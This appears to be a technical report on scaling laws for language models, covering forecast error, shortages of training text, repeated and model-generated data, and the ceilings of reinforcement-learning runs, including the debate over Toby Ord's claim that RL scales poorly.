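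Even the order of the text can make a loss curve rough. Trinity's software originally fed long documents into training in consecutive pieces, so a few documents could dominate a batch. For the last phase, the team began drawing pieces at random from a large pool of documents, and the step-to-step variation in loss fell by a factor of 2.4. The data mixture changed at the same point, so the new method may not be the only cause.

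### How a fit can mislead

A forecast can be wrong even if every run behind it went perfectly. One reason is that the curve may bend beyond the range of the small runs. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula that allows for this. With one bend, it is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α) · (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

When compute is well below d, the last factor is almost exactly 1 and the formula is an ordinary scaling law with exponent α. Well above d, the exponent becomes α + c, so the curve is flatter after the bend if c is negative and steeper if c is positive. f sets how gradual the change is.

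Suppose that α is 0.15, and that a bend at 10^24 FLOP lowers the exponent to 0.05, with f at 0.5. For a model trained with 10^22 FLOP, the bend would widen the gap between the loss and the floor by about five parts in a million, far too little to measure. At 10^26 FLOP, it would widen the gap by 58%, so a forecast gap of 0.10 would become 0.16. Even very careful runs below 10^22 FLOP could not have revealed this bend, so a successful forecast is only evidence that the curve has no large bend up to the size of the run that tested it.

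The floor is another source of error, and Chinchilla is the best-known case. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) raised the Chinchilla law's floor from 1.69 to about 1.82 in the Epoch AI refit, using data they reconstructed from a graph. The two versions predict similar losses for Chinchilla itself, 1.94 and 1.97. For a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, the original predicts 1.81 and the refit predicts 1.89. A developer who relied on the original law could therefore see a shortfall of 0.07 in a run that followed the refitted law exactly. That shortfall would exceed the 0.05 threshold, even though it came entirely from the fit.

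The opposite mistake is to leave the floor out of the formula. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an analysis of further training on mathematics, found that a formula without a floor predicts too low a loss at very large compute, so a model that is training normally would look worse than forecast.

Even with the right formula, small runs may not determine the forecast for larger ones. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of runs, including those from Chinchilla, Llama 3 and Delphi. They then looked for other constants that fit the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run, the most optimistic and pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

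Even these large factors correspond to fairly small differences in loss. If a scaling law has an exponent of 0.15 and the loss is 0.10 above its floor, 14 times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.03, and 146 times lowers it by about 0.05. So the ambiguity can be as large as the gap one is trying to detect. The extremes also overstate the typical error, since Delphi's forecast, from one of the same sets of runs, turned out well. Poor optimization explains part of the range too. Fits close to the standard procedure were 2% to 180% worse than the best possible fit, by their own measure of error.

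A forecast's error bars don't necessarily solve this. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Conformalized Scaling Laws* shows in a simulation that conventional confidence intervals are too narrow outside the range of the fitted runs. These intervals are calculated on the assumptions that the formula is correct and the errors are well behaved, and both are most likely to fail in extrapolation.

### What small models can show

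Badly chosen settings can distort the small runs. *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), tests how much this matters. The team fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked the laws against models of up to 268 million. At each size, the team tried randomly chosen settings, such as learning rates, and kept the best result.

The team could see no scaling law with only 4 combinations of settings per model size. With 16, the law was still too noisy to estimate. With 64, it was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. The much-debated choice of how to count parameters made little difference.

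Smaller models were much harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. This difference could easily produce a false sign of a scaling limit. If a developer puts the same modest effort into tuning every size, the smallest models will be furthest from their best possible loss. The fitted curve will then tend to be too steep and the forecast loss for the large model too low, so the large model will do worse than forecast even though nothing is wrong with it.

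Extrapolating a long way is risky even after careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit with independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely. Far enough beyond the data, a forecast consists almost entirely of the estimated floor, so comparing two architectures there relies on the least reliable part of each fit.

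The team ran into this problem when it compared two versions of the transformer, one that normalizes the numbers in the network before each layer's main operation and one that normalizes them after. Normalizing first gave better results over the sizes tested. When the team let each version have its own floor, normalizing after appeared to overtake normalizing first at some larger size. When it gave both the same floor, normalizing first stayed ahead. Both assumptions predicted the held-out models about equally well. To show an architectural wall, meaning that one architecture has a lower floor than another, researchers therefore need runs large enough for the curve to be visibly levelling off.

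### From loss to task scores

Reports of a scaling limit usually begin with a disappointing test score, because users care about what a model can do. Predicting test scores from loss adds further uncertainty. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI also forecast the model's success rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. The forecast was accurate, but OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. On one task, for example, earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

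A model can improve without its accuracy rising, because a test usually counts only whether the answer is right. For example, four successively larger models might answer a question with four options, each giving one of the wrong options a probability of 0.28. If they give the right option 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, the first three get the question wrong and the fourth gets it right. The score jumps only at the fourth model, although the probability of the right option rose by the same amount each time.

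Marin saw this pattern across the Delphi suite. Below about 10^21 FLOP, accuracy stayed near chance while the probability that the models assigned to the right answer improved smoothly. To forecast scores, the team therefore first predicts this probability from compute, then converts it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other models.

Scores on many tasks don't follow a regular curve. Lourie and two colleagues reanalysed published data in a 2025 paper, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. As few as 39% of the tasks scaled reliably, according to the summary in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Other researchers have found tasks on which scores jump suddenly, fall as models grow, or fall and then rise.

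If that share applied to a typical set of ten benchmarks, about six would have no reliable trend against which to judge a new model. One or two flat scores among those six would then be normal even in a run that had not reached a scaling limit. A critic who picked out the flat scores after the release could mistake them for evidence of one.

Other researchers are more optimistic about forecasting scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* predicts accuracy directly from compute with a two-parameter formula. Its experiments go up to models of 17 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens. The formula assumes a fixed ratio of training tokens to model parameters, which developers often change. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict scores from the full distribution of token losses instead of their average.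 Its mean error on 66 tasks was about 2%, though errors on a few tasks could still be large. Some of the apparent unreliability of forecasts may therefore come from reducing a model's predictions to one average loss.

The training data matters even more. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites earlier findings that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. The paper's own models fitted this pattern on several simple tests. The relationship doesn't hold when the training data differs, so a new model can have a lower loss than its predecessor and still do worse on a benchmark.

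Post-training also changes the relationship between pretraining and test scores. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest scores that models reach at each level of pretraining compute. These stayed fairly stable over time for most kinds of task but kept rising for mathematical reasoning. A large model with last year's post-training could therefore score lower on a mathematics test than a smaller, newer model, even if the large model's pretraining loss had matched its forecast exactly.

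## Training when new text runs short

The forecasts discussed so far assume that a developer can find more new text for each larger run. If there isn't enough, the developer has to train a larger network on the same text or train on it several times. Each complete pass through the text is called an epoch.

During the first epoch, the loss on the training text stays close to the loss on held-out text, because the model predicts every token before training on it. From the second epoch on, the model can partly recall the text. The training loss then keeps falling while the held-out loss flattens and, with enough repetition, rises. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) models this with two power laws, one for the falling training loss and one for the growing gap between the two losses. Their sum gives a held-out loss that falls at first and later rises.

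A shortage of text can also limit training without any repetition, because enlarging a network helps less and less when the amount of text is fixed. Under the Chinchilla law, if a developer divides compute optimally between network size and text, the loss added by limited size is about 0.82 times the loss added by limited text. An infinitely large network would remove only the part due to size, leaving 55% of the gap between the current loss and the lowest loss possible under the law. A developer who could also add text would reach the same loss with about 50 times the original compute, so enlarging the network alone can never improve the loss by more than that once text runs out.

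If a model has stopped improving because it ran short of text, training the same architecture on fresh text would lower its held-out loss again, as it would have for Gopher, but fresh text would not help if the architecture has reached its limit. If a rival architecture also learns more from scarce text, researchers can tell whether the text or the architecture is the limit only by comparing the two architectures again with plenty of text.

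### The stock of public text

The most widely used estimate, from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2024), puts the effective stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The full paper, which Villalobos and colleagues first posted in 2022 and later revised, starts from the size of Google's index. They estimate that it contains 250 billion pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens, and their full simulation has a median of 510 trillion. They think developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making their models noticeably worse, which would leave about 50 trillion to 200 trillion distinct tokens. They then scale the number up because a developer can use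 the same text more than once. The 300 trillion therefore already includes repetition, and a developer who plans to repeat it four times would be counting the repetition twice.

If trends continued, the largest training runs would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028. Developers who train small models on unusually large amounts of text would use it up sooner. Epoch AI still had this estimate on its website in May 2026.

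An earlier forecast, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Villalobos and colleagues pushed the date later after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could replace books and scientific papers, and that repeating text did little harm. The first finding raised their estimate of good text about fivefold, and the second raised it by another factor of two to five.

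The 2028 date may also be too early, because it is based on an assumed training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 50 times the size of the 10^27 FLOP run that Josh You did not expect until 2027.

Published token counts for training datasets are well below the estimated stock of text. According to Epoch AI's list of training datasets, Meta used 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4 and Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3-235B, both released in April 2025. Moonshot used 16 trillion for Kimi K2, released that July. The list also gives 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but 23 trillion for a smaller model OpenAI released the same day. Epoch AI doesn't mark which values are estimates, so the 150 trillion figure is weak evidence of how much text OpenAI has.

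Epoch AI also finds that language datasets have grown 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would have grown to 133 trillion by April 2026. DeepSeek's datasets have grown much more slowly. The company reports more than 32 trillion tokens for its V4 models of 2026, about twice the 15 trillion that Epoch AI lists for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. A shortage of good text could explain the slower growth, but so could a shortage of chips.

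### How much a repeated token is worth

In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, the first large study of training on repeated text. They trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. In one comparison, they trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model on four passes through 44 billion tokens, and an identical model on one pass through 178 billion unique tokens. The model trained on repeated text finished with a held-out loss only 0.5% higher.

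They replaced the amount of text in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first epoch. R\* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and the fit put it at about 15. With 1 trillion distinct tokens, the formula gives:

| Epochs | Tokens processed (trillions) | Equivalent fresh tokens (trillions) |
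|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 16 |

Too much repetition can make a model worse, although under this formula it would only stop helping. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise midway through some runs, such as those with 44 epochs, and acknowledged that their formula badly underestimated the final loss in these cases. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that the loss began to rise after too many repetitions, both in ordinary pretraining and in later training on a narrower subject.

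In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for repeated text to the Chinchilla law. Their simplest version counts repeated tokens as new but adds P·R·N/U to the loss, where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repetitions (R) and with the number of parameters (N) relative to the amount of distinct text (U). They fitted the penalty to hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters.

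They also tested the law's advice. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, they trained the model that each of three laws recommended:

| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues (full version) | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

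All three options had the same text and compute, so the difference came entirely from how the developer used the compute. If the developer had tried only the first option and found the result disappointing, they would have underestimated how much a model could still learn from the text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared each with models of the same size that saw only fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs in models that processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in models that processed 300.

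A rule such as "four epochs are safe" is therefore too simple. Chai and Xiong's formula for the loss added by repetition depends on the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens, as does Lovelace and colleagues' penalty. For a model with 300 million parameters, four epochs over 6 billion tokens would raise the loss by about 0.003 bits per byte compared with fresh text. Four epochs over 600 million tokens would raise it by about 0.031.

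This also explains why larger models can seem to handle repetition worse. In separate runs with a fixed amount of distinct text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew with the model, the best number hardly changed.

Chai and Xiong's formula also predicts that, with a fixed supply of text, extra compute eventually stops helping. For 500 million distinct tokens, the predicted loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and a larger network or another epoch makes it worse. On a graph of loss against compute, this would look very much like a limit of the architecture, although more text would move it.

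The order of the repeats matters too. Training on one portion of the data several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out. Researchers could therefore mistake a badly ordered dataset for one that is too small.

### A better recipe for the same text

The point at which extra compute stops helping also depends on the training recipe. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text for most of their experiments.

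With the standard recipe, training for too many epochs raised the loss, and so did using too many parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of epochs tuned for each. The lowest loss the recipe reached was 3.75.

They then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero during training and makes it harder for a network to memorize its text. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, and the fitted curve approached 3.43. Lovelace and colleagues similarly found that a tenfold increase in weight decay reduced their repetition penalty by about 70%.

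Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further with ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained models. Each model starts from different random numbers and sees the text in a different order, so it may pick up different patterns. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the limit Kim and colleagues had estimated for a single model of any size. They estimated that the loss would approach 3.17 if both the number of models and their size grew without limit.

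The figures of 3.43 and 3.17 are extrapolations, and the second is extrapolated from values that were themselves extrapolated. The measured gains are smaller but still large. The best ensemble, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reached a loss for which the standard recipe would have needed 3.75 times as much text. At the extrapolated limit, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much.

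Kim and colleagues achieved these gains with the same text and basic transformer design, reducing the lowest reachable loss by several tenths of a nat. The standard recipe therefore plateaued before reaching the limit of the architecture or of what could be learned from the text.

It is less clear whether the savings would hold at the scale of commercial models. Kim and colleagues found similar savings with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but DeepSeek-V4 was trained on about 20,000 times as many. If a fivefold saving did carry over, the same supply of text would support about 27 times as much compute, because a developer who keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed needs text in proportion to the square root of compute. However, training many large models for an ensemble would use up much of that compute.

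### Text generated by models

Developers can also have models write new training text, and models can produce plenty of it. OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, according to a press report that Villalobos and colleagues cite. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than Alibaba used to train Qwen3-235B.

Villalobos and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether this text teaches a model anything. Models trained repeatedly on the output of other models can lose the rarer features of human writing, and their output becomes more uniform. The results are better in mathematics, programming and games, where a developer can check the answers and keep only the correct ones. Testing whether a program works, for example, adds information that wasn't in the original text.

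Kim and colleagues found that generated text can help even without such checks. They had a model with 300 million parameters produce text without a prompt, then trained a new model of the same size on this text mixed with the original 200 million tokens. The new model did much better than the first, and its loss matched the 3.43 they had estimated for an infinitely large network. The best single model trained without generated text had a loss of 3.57. When an ensemble of eight models wrote the text instead, a single new model reached 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble itself.

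Kim and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from a teacher no better informed than itself because it effectively combines the patterns the teacher found with those it finds on its own, much as an ensemble of models does. If so, generated text helps the model use the original text more fully but adds no new facts about the world, so it would delay a shortage without ending it. The experiment also kept the original text in the mixture, which Kim and colleagues think prevented the deterioration seen in other studies.

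Developers also have alternatives to generated text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could double the effective amount of text, even for models tested only on natural language. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. They don't expect developers to use much of this, because doing so would violate users' privacy and competing companies control it. Using all of it would delay the projected shortage by only about a year and a half.

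### When an old model learns less from new text

Returns can also fall when a developer has plenty of new text but keeps training an old model. Liew and Kato (2025) studied this in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, using more than 450 runs and models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained a base model on web pages, then either trained it further on code or mathematics, or enlarged it and kept training. The longer the first stage, the less each additional token helped in the second.

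Their formula for the final loss is

L = A·D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃·log D₁) + E

D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of tokens in the first and second stages, and the other letters are fitted constants. A longer first stage gives the second a better start but makes the exponent on D₂ smaller. If α₂ were 0.20 and α₃ were 0.005 (invented values), ten times as much second-stage text would remove about 18% of the loss above the floor after a first stage of 10 billion tokens, but only about 13% after a first stage of 1 trillion.

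If this continued, a base model with less training would eventually overtake one with more. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover but found no clear evidence of it. In their longest runs, with up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, random variation was too large to tell whether it occurred. They found that a model trained from scratch eventually did better than one of the same size made by enlarging an already trained model.

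If o1 and o3 reused GPT-4o's base model, this effect may partly explain the flat part of OpenAI's loss chart. A developer whose model improves less and less with further training should train a new model on the same text before concluding that the architecture is the cause.

### Are the largest runs short of text?

The clearest sign of a shortage is a widening gap between training loss and held-out loss. No published loss curve from a leading laboratory shows this gap, but outsiders couldn't see it if it existed. OpenAI's chart includes only held-out losses, and the Trinity Large curve includes only training loss, which would keep falling even if the model were memorizing repeated text. The large laboratories also don't publish how many times they train their models on each source.

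Lovelace and colleagues call repetition "already widespread", and Villalobos and colleagues say one to four epochs is typical. The experiments suggest that training on repeated text at those levels is only slightly worse than training on fresh text, as long as there is enough distinct text for the size of the model. OpenAI's held-out loss also fell quickly in 2026, so a shortage of new text can't have stopped its pretraining from improving, though it may have made the improvement smaller or more expensive.

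A rough calculation suggests that public text will last for at least one more large increase in training compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens, which could be four epochs over 15 trillion distinct tokens. A run of 10^28 FLOP needs about 180 trillion, or four epochs over 46 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues consider 50 trillion to 200 trillion distinct tokens usable, so the larger run would need slightly less than their low estimate. A developer who wants a smaller model that is cheaper to run would need more tokens. Both results assume that repeated text works as well at this scale as it did in Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, the largest of which used less than 1 trillion tokens.

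The GPT-4.5 team's experience is a reason to doubt that the margin is so comfortable. By the same calculation, a run with ten times GPT-4's compute needs only about 26 trillion tokens, yet the team already considered itself limited by data. It may have required text of higher quality than "usable", or had access to less text.

The shortage may also affect some subjects much earlier than others. A developer could train a model on most web pages once but repeat a small collection of mathematics or a rare language many times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) studies this kind of mix of plentiful and scarce text. The model could overfit the scarce text while its average loss keeps falling, so the developer would need to measure held-out loss separately for each subject to notice.

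## Reinforcement learning runs and their ceilings

RL needs much less new text than pretraining, because the model generates its own training material. A developer supplies problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that did better than its average on that problem.

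Developers usually track an RL run by its pass rate, the share of attempts at held-out problems that are correct. The pass rate cannot exceed 100%, and flaws or gaps in the test set can make it level off well below that. If 600 of 1,000 test problems are easy for a model and the other 400 are far too hard or have wrong answer keys, the pass rate will stop rising at about 60%, even if the model is still improving on problems of intermediate difficulty, which the test lacks.

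Progress also depends on the choice of training problems. A model learns nothing from a problem if its attempts are all right or all wrong, because none of them scores above the average. It therefore learns less and less from a fixed set of problems as it masters them.

### The shape of an RL curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) on finding out whether RL runs are as predictable as pretraining. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, from which they kept 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the results:

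R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate has risen halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Their longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. The fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. With an invented starting pass rate of 30%, the formula gives:

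| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 37.2% |
| 10,909 | 50% | 47.3% |
| 25,000 | 80% | 57.7% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 62.1% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 63.7% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 64.5% |

Increasing compute from 100,000 to 1,000,000 GPU-hours would add less than one percentage point. Far above the midpoint, the formula behaves like the scaling law for loss, but with an exponent of 1.70 instead of about 0.15. Doubling the compute removes about two thirds of the remaining distance to the ceiling, whereas in pretraining it removes about a tenth of the loss above the floor. A single RL run therefore achieves most of its possible gain fairly quickly, and a developer who wants more has to raise the ceiling.

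Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to forecast the rest of the run, and the results followed the forecast closely. This is a fairly weak test, because by then the curve was so flat that it predicted a further gain of only about one or two points, depending on the starting pass rate. A forecast of no further improvement would have been almost as accurate. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the estimated ceilings varied by up to 1.5 points, which is about as large as the predicted gain.

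The forecast ruled out a continued steep climb. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 100%. Leaving out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's estimate to 74%, while the sigmoid still gave 64.5%.

RL forecasts also extrapolate over a smaller range of compute than the pretraining forecasts described earlier. Marin predicted the loss of its largest Delphi model from runs with about 1/300 of the compute. Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of an RL run from its first half. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, they fitted the curve to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000, less than a threefold increase.

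### What raises the ceiling

The fits put the ceiling at different heights for different models and settings:

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Same model, answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Same model, larger batch | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

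The standard settings allowed about 14,000 tokens for the reasoning and solution together. Allowing more raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, so the original ceiling was partly due to the token limit. A larger batch, meaning more attempts before each parameter update, also raised the ceiling by 3.5 points.

Both changes slowed early progress. With a starting pass rate of 30%, the formula gives a pass rate of about 58% after 8,000 GPU-hours for the standard settings and only 43% for the larger batch. The larger batch overtakes the standard settings at around 38,000 GPU-hours. A laboratory that compared the two in short runs would therefore choose the standard settings, which have the lower ceiling.

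One ceiling came from rounding. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. RL is very sensitive to this mismatch. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Someone who had seen only the first curve could have mistaken 52% for the model's limit. The fix raised the ceiling almost as much as replacing the 8-billion-parameter model with Scout.

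The formula that turns rewards into updates also affected the ceiling. DAPO, a widely used version, limits how much a change in a token's probability can affect a single update, and adjusting that limit moved the ceiling. Two alternatives, CISPO and GSPO, had clearly higher ceilings than DAPO in the first round of experiments.

Most other choices, such as how to average over attempts of different lengths and how to scale the rewards, affected how fast the run approached its ceiling. Sending each updated model to the generating chips immediately, instead of waiting for them to finish a whole batch, also mainly saved time.

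The distinction between choices that change the ceiling and choices that mainly affect speed isn't clean, though. Khatri and colleagues put the selection of training problems in the second group, but in one of their tests, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling. They also combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL and then reversed them one at a time. This time the ceiling stayed within about two points after every reversal, even without the more precise arithmetic, although that fix helped again on Scout. Each fitted ceiling is therefore specific to a combination of model, problems and recipe.

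### What OpenAI and xAI disclosed

The large developers have published much less than this. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 with two graphs of its accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. Accuracy rose smoothly with the logarithm of RL compute in one graph and with the logarithm of time spent thinking in the other, but OpenAI left the amounts of compute off the axes. With a single attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 exams and GPT-4o averaged 12%.

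When it announced o3, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had increased both RL compute and reasoning at answer time by another order of magnitude and still saw "clear performance gains". It compared the trend to the one in GPT pretraining. But the middle of a sigmoid also climbs smoothly, and OpenAI did not estimate where the curve would level off.

xAI went furthest in compute. For Grok 4, released in July 2025, xAI says that it ran RL "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. It also says that new infrastructure and algorithms made its training six times as compute-efficient, and that it extended its checkable training problems from mainly mathematics and code to many more fields. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that Grok 4's RL used ten times as much compute as Grok 3's, by xAI's own account.

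That cluster could use 100,000 GPU-hours in half an hour, so even the longest run by Khatri and colleagues was tiny by comparison. Their results show how RL ceilings can arise but not where a frontier developer would reach one. Grok 4 is also hard to place on any such curve, because xAI changed the training problems and the formula assumes that the model and the problems stay the same.

### Toby Ord's case that RL scales poorly

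*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by Toby Ord, compares the returns to RL with the returns to longer reasoning, using OpenAI's graphs for o1. Ord reads them as showing that 100 times as much inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He concludes that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain, or 10,000 times as much to get from 20% to 80%.

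Ord found roughly the same rate in OpenAI's graph for o3, where the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. He also found that o3 could match o1's results with about a third of the tokens. By his rule, ten times as much RL should produce that reduction.

The 10,000 figure is a round number. At exactly 33 points per hundredfold increase, a gain of 60 points would take about 4,300 times the compute, and the o3 graph implies about 7,400 times, both still very large increases.

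His next step is less secure. He takes two earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute, roughly the jump between GPT generations, improves a model as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. He then doubles the orders of magnitude from three to six, which gives a millionfold increase in RL compute for one such jump. He calculates that for Grok 4 this would mean replacing every GPU in its data centre with five data centres of that size and using five years of the world's electricity.

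Ord also argues that most of the benefit of RL comes from letting a model use longer reasoning well. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier model it was probably based on. RL improved the results somewhat when answers stayed the same length, but the larger gain came from answers about 30 times as long. A developer pays for RL once, but it pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

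Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first because RL started from almost nothing. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total by about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, which xAI's launch chart suggested was true of Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the first version of his essay, Ord expected at most one more tenfold increase in RL that would add little to the total. In the preprint a month later, he allowed for a hundredfold one.

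The replies mostly accept that RL will get more expensive but dispute how little improvement it brings. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read his slopes from a few points on graphs without numbered axes. It also points out that ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the method used for DeepSeek's R1, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3. If better methods doubled the slope in Ord's graph, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times the compute instead of 10,000. Such improvements are plausible because OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total.

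A steeper curve doesn't necessarily go higher, however. ScaleRL still levelled off at 61% with its standard settings. Ord's argument is about how much compute each gain requires, while Khatri and colleagues also measured where the gains stop. OpenAI's scores rose over four orders of magnitude of RL compute, a far wider range than any of Khatri and colleagues' curves would have taken to flatten. This is probably because OpenAI kept changing its problems and methods, which can move the ceiling.

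A reader commenting on *How well does RL scale?*, a forum copy of the essay, suggested that the slope is poor because harder problems need longer answers, but each answer is still graded only once, as right or wrong, so the model learns less per token. Ord worked out the effect using DeepSeek's R1 as an example. Its answers grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of the number of steps will rise half as fast with the logarithm of compute.

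The reader expected the true disadvantage to be smaller than Ord's estimate. Ord's numbers imply that RL compute must grow by the cube of the increase in pretraining it replaces, so replacing a 100-fold increase takes a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute. The reader guessed an exponent of 1.5 to 2 rather than 3, which would lower that to between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold. Neither estimate of the exponent is well established, and a small change in it changes the result by a large factor.

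The reader also suggested controlling the length of answers. Khatri and colleagues did this by interrupting the model and telling it to finish, but the ceiling was higher when they allowed longer answers. Shortening answers to save compute can therefore limit what the model eventually learns.

Ord's point about the budget doesn't depend on the exact exponent. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* had similarly forecast after o3 that if RL compute grew tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training budgets within perhaps a year and then grow only about fourfold a year. Progress from RL could then slow for lack of money and chips, even if the returns to each tenfold increase stayed the same.

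### New abilities or likelier answers?

Ord's critics also argue that RL lets models do things that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of extra reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model new ways to solve problems or only makes it more likely to produce good solutions that it already produced occasionally.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues used pass@k to test whether RL adds ability. This measure counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. An average score can't settle the question because a base model may be able to solve a problem but do so only once in a hundred attempts. They reasoned that if RL adds ability, the trained model should still solve more problems when both models get many attempts. Instead, the base models caught up at large k, producing correct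 answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts.

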